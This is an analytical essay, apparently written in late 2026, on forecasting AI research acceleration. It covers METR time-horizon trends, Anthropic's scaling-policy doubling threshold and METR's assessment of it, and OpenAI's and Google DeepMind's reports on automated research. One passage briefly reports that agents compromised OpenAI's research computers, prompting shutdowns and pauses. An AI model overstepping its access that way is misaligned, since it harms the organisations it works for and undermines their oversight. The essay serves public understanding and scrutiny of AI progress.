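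If the 80% time horizon is about six hours now, as Todd projected, even the lower requirement of one working year is 8.4 doublings away. At a steady 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach it in the middle of 2029. In August, Kokotajlo's estimate from the time horizon was close to his median of November 2027, so he must have assumed that growth would speed up. On a simple calculation, each doubling would have to take nearly 30% less time than the one before to meet that date.

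The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* doubts whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. For example, AI might learn to finish tidy, well-specified projects of any length but still be unable to decide which projects a company needs. The time horizon would then pass every proposed threshold without AI replacing the company's programmers.

### If the trend bends

In Redwood Research's April post on large software tasks, Greenblatt gives a reason to expect the time horizon to grow faster. An AI that can notice and correct its own mistakes can keep working on a task of any length, so beyond some point each doubling should be easier than the last. AI could also speed up the research that produces its successors. The table shows how much this acceleration would matter, starting from a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026.

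| Growth of the 50% time horizon | Reaches 2,000 hours | Reaches 6,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | Mid-2030 | Mid-2031 |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | Autumn 2028 | March 2029 |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less than the last | April 2028 | July 2028 |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 20% less than the last | January 2028 | February 2028 |

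If the bend is strong enough, the threshold has little effect on the date. In the last row, tripling the threshold delays the date by only about six weeks, and the time horizon becomes infinite by May 2028. People who disagree about the bend can therefore disagree by years about the date, even if they accept the same data and threshold.

If the doubling time shrank slowly, the change would be hard to detect in time. After a year of steady doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon would be about 270 hours. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would be about 390 hours. That is only 1.4 times as long, and METR's margin of error on a single model is often a factor of two in either direction. Testing several models on the same tasks would make the difference easier to detect, but much of the wait would be over by the time there were enough models.

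Forecasts that the time horizon's growth rate would change have had a mixed record. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly good arguments that the time horizon might reach eight hours by August of that year. Instead it kept doubling about every 135 days, without any very large jumps. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) predicted that growth would slow that year and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. The post's reasoning was that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and could not keep expanding it so fast once it used a large share of their computing power. METR's figure for November does not yet show a slowdown.

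The same post estimated that, at the current pace, models would have time horizons of about six months in early 2028, and that this would probably be enough to double the speed of research inside AI companies. If AI had already doubled Anthropic's pace by the autumn of 2026, it did so when the best public models had horizons only about a fortieth as long. Anthropic's internal models may have had longer horizons, but probably not forty times longer. So either the doubling is an overestimate, or AI can speed up research a great deal with a much shorter horizon than the post assumed.

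### Too few long tasks

The uncertainty is greatest for the best models, which matter most for a takeoff forecast. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 took eight hours or more, and METR had human times for only five of those. None took more than 30 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, a time horizon would take 13 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top.

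Because there are so few long tasks, a strong model's time horizon also depends on details that have little to do with them. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks. When METR changed all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% time horizon almost doubled. The 50% figure fell because the failures had made the fitted curve shallower, which raised the estimate for long tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the 50% figure to about seven hours, mostly because those tasks included a handful of machine-learning problems on which the model did well.

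METR's new tasks should help, since many would take people far longer than the old ones. But people can rarely spend weeks on a test, so METR will probably have to estimate how long more of the tasks take people. In METR's experience, 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time.

The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every time horizon were too long by this factor, the doubling time would not change, and a forecast date would move by only about four months at the current pace. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used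 better engineers to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

Even if the doubling time is reliable, the doublings may not be equal advances. Nguyen and Fithian estimated that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Growth in the time horizon below 30 minutes may partly overstate how much models improved. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between human time and difficulty was close to steady, but the data cannot show whether it stays that way up to 2,000 hours. The date would come sooner if difficulty barely rises over part of that range, and later if it rises steeply.

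### Tasks that are easy to check

An AI's time horizon also depends on the kind of work. If Greenblatt's spring estimates still held in November, a model with a 27-hour time horizon on METR's tasks would have one about 20 times as long, or 540 hours, on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. On typical work inside AI companies, where he thought time horizons were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, the model's would be about 11 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, going from 11 hours to 540 would take about 20 months, almost as long as the wait in the illustration.

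Greenblatt saw a similar gap in his own trials. Using the same set-up, he had AI work on two very large software projects and one AI research problem. On the software, it did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On the research problem, it made only a few days to a little over a week of progress, mostly because it was poor at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue. Three projects are too few to give a precise ratio, but the gap is large enough to matter.

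Some AI research does resemble the easily checked software tasks. Greenblatt's examples include building internal tools and writing a faster version of an experiment from a precise specification. He expects success at such work to give a moderate speed-up, after which the tasks AI still did badly would hold companies back.

METR's November tests included some of that harder work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on tasks like these, but a time horizon of 27 hours on checkable tasks does not measure that performance. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds far shorter time horizons in data on OpenAI's and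 Google's own work.

### What a reading at the end of the year can rule out

If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 350 hours, or nine working weeks, at the end of 2027. At that rate, an Automated Coder could arrive during 2027 only if 350 hours were enough. If it takes 2,000 hours, the horizon would have to double about every two months from now on for one to arrive by the end of that year. However, METR tests public models, and a company with an unreleased model one doubling ahead would reach each threshold 3.6 months earlier.

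If the time horizon had stayed near five hours through 2026, that would have been strong evidence against takeoff in 2027, because AI would have needed six doublings in a year just to reach 350 hours. The growth that did occur leaves 2027 possible, but it is weaker evidence in favour, because many people who expected takeoff in the 2030s also expected the trend to continue. Even a much higher figure would not have confirmed the forecast, because AI can already do months of easily checked software work and companies still need their programmers.

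For anyone who expects steady growth, the forecast for 2027 therefore depends on where they think the threshold is. If they think there is a 20% chance that 350 hours is enough, they should give an Automated Coder about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Later readings can test that judgement by ruling out thresholds that are too low. A time horizon of 27 hours has apparently not been enough. 350 hours will be ruled out too if AI reaches it and companies would still rather keep their programmers than their AI.

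## Anthropic's doubling threshold and METR's assessment

The time horizon measures what AI can do, but forecasters have to guess how much that speeds up research. A change in the pace of AI progress itself would be a more direct sign of takeoff, and Anthropic has committed to watching for one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards if the pace doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. METR spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, and most of the METR team concluded that the pace had roughly doubled.

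### What counts as a doubling

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic will consider the threshold for automated AI research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold crossed if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which requires two things:

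- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as in the fastest extended period it has seen without significant help from AI. An extended period means at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that a continuation of the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration. Extra staff, computing power and general productivity do not count as automation.

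The policy defines a doubled pace as two years' worth of progress in one year. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year, since two ordinary years give 9 × 9. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which need not double the pace.

Anthropic's doubling threshold is closer to a resolution criterion for the start of takeoff than most of the milestones in forecasts. The policy specifies a number, a baseline and a cause, whereas definitions of takeoff include only the phrase "much faster". Unlike the Automated Coder milestone, the threshold can be judged without guessing what a company would do in a choice it will never face. The condition about further acceleration is also meant to exclude a single lucky year.

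Deciding whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold still takes a good deal of judgement. Anthropic could cross it by expecting a doubling that has not happened yet. The policy does not name the index that should measure capabilities, and the words "plausible" and "substantially" make its requirement about the cause easy to meet. Half of the baseline is hypothetical, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 without AI.

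Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy's implementation, have the final say on each risk report. Finding that the company had crossed the threshold would create obligations, which gives it some reason to delay the finding. For example, if Anthropic heavily redacted its public report on the models involved, an outside reviewer would have to examine a nearly complete version.

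The test can change too. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy had one threshold for automating entry-level research and another for a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling". The policy then went through five versions between February and July 2026. Anthropic publishes each change, so outsiders can hold it to the wording of a given date, but a forecast that relied on "Anthropic's threshold" would need to name the version.

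Even an undisputed doubling would not count as takeoff for most forecasters, who date its start from the point when AI fully automates coding or research. The pace could double while people still directed all the work, and then stay at the new level.

### From "not yet" to "may imminently"

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on 14 August, covering February to July. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found that rating less confident than before and noted that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the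 maximum for the tests to register much further improvement.

The private version of the report was less definite about the factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

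METR was right about the wording. No estimate of this kind is accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but people who read only the public version were told that Anthropic was below the threshold without being told that it might be above it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". Both findings can be true because research can speed up well before any model can cause a catastrophe. METR published the review on 5 November, so for almost three months the public had only Anthropic's assessment that the threshold had not yet been crossed.

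Anthropic changed its own position in the same week, less than three months after its earlier statement. Cotra reports that Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before it sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### How METR carried out the assessment

METR published its main assessment on the same day as the review. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

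Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, but could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The benchmark scores therefore came from Anthropic, and METR could check Anthropic's analysis of the scores more easily than their accuracy.

Most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Some members disagreed with this estimate. It covers only well-specified tasks, and AI has improved more slowly at work that is hard to check.

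The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the baseline period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic had hardly sped up, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

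Saturation helps explain why this assumption has so much influence. Once a model solves nearly every task in a benchmark, its score depends on the few hardest ones, and any index based on that score requires an assumption about how much harder those are. If an index measured ability by the odds of success, going from 95% to 98% would count as much as going from 50% to 72%. Treating those gains as equal is a guess about the remaining tasks, and it most affects the newest models, which are also the ones that determine whether progress has accelerated.

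### What the unreleased models add

Outsiders normally date AI progress by product launches, but a company may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Anthropic's August report described a "Model 2" that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR's data included several such models, dated by when most Anthropic employees could first use them.

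Launch dates can distort the pace of progress even when the company eventually releases every model. If two models reach employees six months apart, but the company releases the first after one month and the second after four months, the public sees a gap of nine months and progress appears a third slower than it was.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), writes that the unreleased models continue along the steeper line. He says this rules out the possibility that capabilities jumped once in 2026, when Mythos arrived, and then improved at the old rate. The public models' scores alone would leave that possibility open. Anthropic's documentation for a recent Haiku model had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and the newer internal models raised it to about 1.9.

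These extra points are not all independent. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) notes that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and infers that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress on the current trend. The unreleased models therefore strengthen the case for a lasting change, but by less than the same number of independent points would.

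### A jump, a faster trend or both

When Mythos Preview appeared in the spring, it was a single point above the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether this was a fluke, the result of a one-off increase in training compute, or a sign that AI was speeding up research. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that the model was about five times larger. If so, Anthropic had brought forward some future progress and could not keep repeating the increase. The company had also been behind on the index before and might have just caught up.

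METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, and it considers a lasting change more plausible than a jump alone. But dprkay redrew the AECI graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the same points well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, raises the figure to 1.69.

The two accounts would be hard to tell apart. dprkay gives the current trend as about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before. A slope 1.63 times the old one would add about 25 points in a year, so a jump of four points would bring the total to 29. If both patterns then continued for another year, they would differ by only four points, or about seven weeks of progress. The difference matters for the threshold, however, because a year containing a jump could produce two years' worth of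 progress, and so meet the definition of a doubled pace, while giving little reason to expect the same the next year.

dprkay's own view is that METR is right about the present pace, but that the pace was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. On this reading, an average over the whole year slightly understates how fast Anthropic was moving in October. dprkay also warns that the error bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise that happens to match what people expected.

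The baseline could have exaggerated the increase. METR acknowledges that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, and when it included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look larger than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, in which case the competitors' scores are misleading and the higher figure is more accurate.

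The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a third explanation in a comment on the METR report, added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the industry's best models are not improving four times as fast as before. Anthropic's speedup could therefore come from training models to reason on a large scale, as OpenAI's did a year earlier.

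Nostalgebraist's explanation fits the public data well, and it explains why the figure for all developers is lower, since their baseline already includes OpenAI's faster progress. If Anthropic's speedup is a delayed gain from reasoning, its new pace should hold steady, as OpenAI's did, whereas AI that speeds up research should make the pace keep rising. One year of scores is too short to tell which is happening. METR says it has other evidence that AI is responsible, but most of it is secret, so readers cannot compare it with nostalgebraist's explanation.

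### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. Lifland and colleagues put the factor at 1.7 and based their new forecast for 2027 on it. Either factor would meet the policy's condition on cause, which requires only that AI be plausibly responsible for a substantial part of a doubling.

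Karthik Tadepalli, whose version of the research model appeared earlier, argues that growth in computing power for experiments could explain much of the gain. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out. Companies use training compute to build their models and experiment compute to find better ways to build them, and they can expand one faster than the other.

A hypothetical case shows how much this could matter. Suppose algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast as before. With an exponent of 0.55 on labour, AI would have to make researchers 5.3 times as productive to achieve this alone. But if researchers had four times as much experiment compute as the old growth rate would have given them, that would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9. AI would then have to supply only a further factor of 1.3, which means making researchers 1.7 times as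 productive. In proportional terms, compute would be responsible for about two thirds of the acceleration and AI for one third, nearly the reverse of METR's guess.

The contributions of AI and compute are also hard to separate in practice. One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Those experiments need compute, so each input makes the other more useful. Staff would have run fewer experiments without AI or without the extra compute, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

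Hiring is another possible explanation for an acceleration. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, one of them as probably the biggest factor. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers is growing by 50–100% a year. New staff would raise the pace without help from AI, but hiring can explain an acceleration only to the extent that it has sped up or brought in unusually good people.

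In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's chat system, the average staff estimate for October was that the strongest internal model sped up their own work twelvefold. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra observes that it is surprisingly close to the labour uplift of about 10 that she had estimated from a doubled pace.

The October polls fit a doubling of overall progress, but with a plausible correction for staff exaggeration they also fit something short of it. In the spring, Anthropic published a figure of roughly fourfold. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, guessed 1.55 and suspected that well-informed employees would agree with him more than with the published figure. If the October polls were too high by the same proportion, the true uplift would be between 4 and 5. In the simple model with equal exponents, algorithms would then improve a little over twice as fast and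 overall progress would be 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, depending on how much of it comes from algorithms. Without the correction, the twelvefold uplift would make overall progress 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, made an estimate that does not depend on people's sense of their own speed. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to the eightfold rise since 2021–24 in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge each day, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. The estimate is only a lower limit, and it assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which Anthropic itself doubts. Others at METR disagree with Kwa. In the simple model, an uplift of 2 would raise the overall pace by about 20–30%.

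METR also had reasons for its 80% figure that it could not publish. Anthropic's staff had more information than METR but reached no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

### What the redactions hide

The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic said it removed most of the key evidence to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

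Outsiders can check one of the policy's two conditions more easily than the other. They can examine the AECI scores, redraw the trend and argue about the baseline, as dprkay and nostalgebraist did, but they can't examine the cause of the acceleration in the same way. One researcher's favoured interpretation appears in the report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]", so readers know that someone inside Anthropic has a rival explanation but not what it is. Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, though readers still have its conclusion. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises that conclusion as finding no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

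Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, since a list of what made its research faster would be useful to a competitor. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, made this argument but conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR did not endorse the reasoning and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

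METR's judgement deserves a lot of weight. METR was not paid, kept control of its methods and conclusions, and published several results that make its headline figure look less certain. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so they are less likely to have been looking for evidence of one.

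Mowshowitz goes further, reading METR as implying that the secret evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true of the headline figure, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Outsiders should probably treat the hidden evidence as moderate, not decisive, support for METR's conclusion. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and backs journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

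### Crossed, or about to be

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. She concludes from the public report and the policy's wording that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic says it "may imminently" do so. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

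The condition on the cause is easy for Cotra to meet, because AI's role need only be plausible, and even sceptics such as dprkay think AI has contributed. The condition on the pace is a much closer call, and whether it is met depends on which estimate one trusts.

| Estimate of Anthropic's pace | Factor | Reason to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | It uses the redacted evidence as well as the benchmarks |
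| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | It compares the company with its own past |
| AECI, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63–1.69 | It does not treat a one-off gain as part of the trend |
| AECI, all developers' models | 1.4 | It is less affected by a slow stretch at one company |

The policy's baseline is stricter than METR's in one respect. Anthropic has to measure acceleration against the *fastest* extended period before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared the past year with a period that may have been slow. But METR's baseline is stricter in another respect, because its last part includes some of the AI help that the policy excludes. By October 2025, Anthropic's staff were already reporting gains of 20–40% from AI. Removing those gains from the baseline would make the acceleration look slightly larger.

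The central estimate is almost exactly two and the errors are wide, so nobody can say with confidence which side of the threshold Anthropic was on in October. But the policy also counts a doubling that the company expects. If Anthropic thinks a doubling is more likely than not in the coming months, it has met that condition as worded, whatever the pace is today. The phrase "may imminently meet" is just short of a statement that Anthropic expects this. Cotra's reading is therefore the more natural one, although it depends as much on a broad clause in the policy as on METR's measurements.

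Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. It must discuss there whether it believes it has crossed the threshold. If it says yes and heavily redacts the public version, an outside reviewer will see nearly all of the reasoning, and Anthropic will ask for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore give an official answer early in 2027 on whether AI has doubled the company's pace of research, with much of the evidence still confidential.

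## What OpenAI and Google report about their own research

METR's estimate of a doubled pace concerns one company, and outsiders cannot see much of the evidence behind it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of Anthropic's competitors, published figures about their own research in autumn 2026, and neither reported anything close to a doubling. OpenAI had also set itself a goal for September 2026, so one dated prediction about automated research has already reached its deadline.

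### A research intern by September 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to build an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It used "research intern" to mean a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including some tasks that would take an experienced researcher a few days.

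OpenAI did not set a threshold for meeting this definition. Much of its evidence concerns how heavily researchers use AI agents. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The second figure measures running time, whether or not the agents succeed, although Fortune (2026) described it as more than three days of research output.

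OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Such tasks take a person one working day at most, while the definition mentions a few days. The newsletter The Rundown AI noted that the success charts leave out cases whose outcome was uncertain.

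This evidence doesn't prove that OpenAI missed its goal, because human interns also need supervision and the definition allows for it. Two reasonable tests give opposite answers. OpenAI probably had an intern by September if the system only has to finish some multi-day tasks under human direction. It did not have one if the system must finish most such tasks without help, because in October its unaided agents still failed at most tasks of four to eight hours. As Gear Live (2026) observed, OpenAI chose the goal and the definition, then measured and graded the results itself. No one had agreed on a test in 2025, so the deadline passed without settling whether the prediction was right.

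The goal for March 2028 could end the same way. OpenAI describes the automated researcher as one that can work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. The AI Futures Project requires more of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would prefer to the best human staff. OpenAI could therefore meet its 2028 goal without having automated its research. The date is mild evidence against a takeoff in 2027, since OpenAI is aiming for the following year and company leaders' predictions have more often been too early than too late.

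### What agents finish without help

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November. It gave the rates at which agents completed tasks without human intervention, grouped by OpenAI's estimate of how long each task would take a person. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

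Fitting METR's curve to these rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups, gives a rough time horizon. The 50% time horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, so it doubled about every five months. The 80% time horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16, because the gains were proportionally larger on the longer tasks, which made the fitted curve flatter. The 80% figures are much less reliable, because they require extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

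OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Success rates would rise without any improvement in the models if researchers had learned which tasks suit agents, and would understate the improvement if researchers had started assigning harder tasks. Success also varied greatly by type of work, hence the "jagged frontier" in the subtitle. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

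Use of agents grew much faster than their success at tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for 5.7 workdays a day per researcher in October, an elevenfold increase. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about agents' judgement. They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If AI is starting to contribute ideas as well as code, that would matter more for takeoff than the rise in running time, but the evidence here is an anecdote about one model.

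The pseudonymous commenter Grendel1209 sees the November data as evidence against METR's conclusion about Anthropic (*Grendel1209's Shortform*, 2026). The commenter argues that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, it should have sped up OpenAI a great deal too. But the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI had almost levelled off, even as agent use and lines of code rose sharply.

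The comparison is fair, but the summer of 2026 was unusual at OpenAI. On 20 July, after agents had compromised its research computers, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on Astra further, and the computing power for that class of model fell by another 59% within a week, though other models took up most of what was freed. The number of experiments might have kept increasing without these restrictions. A shortage of computing power could also have limited it, and such a shortage would be a lasting obstacle to takeoff.

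### What researchers would give up to keep their AI

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would trade for three months of access to its best agents instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. The median respondent would have given up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) infers from these answers that the newer AI made researchers about 1.3 times as productive. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings a few weeks earlier, but changed position partly because of the survey.

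The inference relies on the simple model of research given earlier, with an exponent of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on experiment compute. If a team would give up 30% of its compute to keep its AI, the gain in labour must be large enough to offset the loss:

uplift^0.55 × 0.7^0.45 = 1, which gives an uplift of about 1.34.

Calculating uplift from headcount needs another assumption. Ten people cannot do ten times the work of one, because they have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others. Tadepalli's figures correspond to a rule in which making everyone s times as fast is worth as much as having s² times as many people. Under that rule, a team that would give up 40% of its people has an uplift of 1/√0.6, or about 1.29.

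The same rule makes the higher estimates from Anthropic look implausible. Tadepalli had previously used an uplift of 7 to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. At that level, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than its best AI. At an uplift of 12, the average answer in Anthropic's informal October polls, it would rather lose more than 99% of its researchers. Tadepalli suspects that few of those researchers would agree. Tadepalli also suspects that people give higher answers when asked for a multiple than for a percentage, so someone who reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim a gain of 1,100%.

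An uplift of 1.3 speeds up algorithmic progress by about 16%. If algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress, overall progress is 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is larger, but not by much, and expects growth in experiment compute to explain a comparable share of Anthropic's acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would raise the overall pace by a factor of 1.24 with no help from AI. Combined with an uplift of 1.3, it would raise the pace by a factor of about 1.4 in the same model.

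The survey deserves more weight than Anthropic's emoji polls because respondents had to compare AI with things whose value they know. The choices are still hypothetical, though, and people may be reluctant to give up colleagues, even hypothetically. The square rule is also uncertain. If people could divide up research with no loss, the headcount answer would imply an uplift of 1.67, and overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. Because GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, the survey also leaves out whatever researchers had already gained from AI by then. This hardly affects the comparison with METR, whose baseline ends in October 2025, so the answers are hard to reconcile with AI having doubled OpenAI's pace since October.

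### No significant speed-up at Google

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, says that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some parts of the work are being automated while people remain involved. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), an article on the technology site Decrypt, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The article also says that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

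A steady rise in the index is good evidence that AI had not doubled Google's pace, but a speed-up of 10% could easily go unnoticed. If an index normally rises 15 points a year, as Anthropic's did before its acceleration, a 10% speed-up would add 1.5 points a year, and the scores of two versions of the same model can differ by that much. Google's finding is therefore compatible with the small effect that Tadepalli infers for OpenAI.

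Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to take a different view a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article defines the term broadly, as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors. Any company that uses coding agents to build models does this to some extent.

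Both statements can be true. AI could help Google release models more often without making its best model improve faster. Kavukcuoglu's remark may also reflect a real change during the autumn, since the October report could not cover work done after it. But Google supported its October finding with measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave no number for "major factor". Until Google updates its index, the interview is weak evidence that its research has accelerated.

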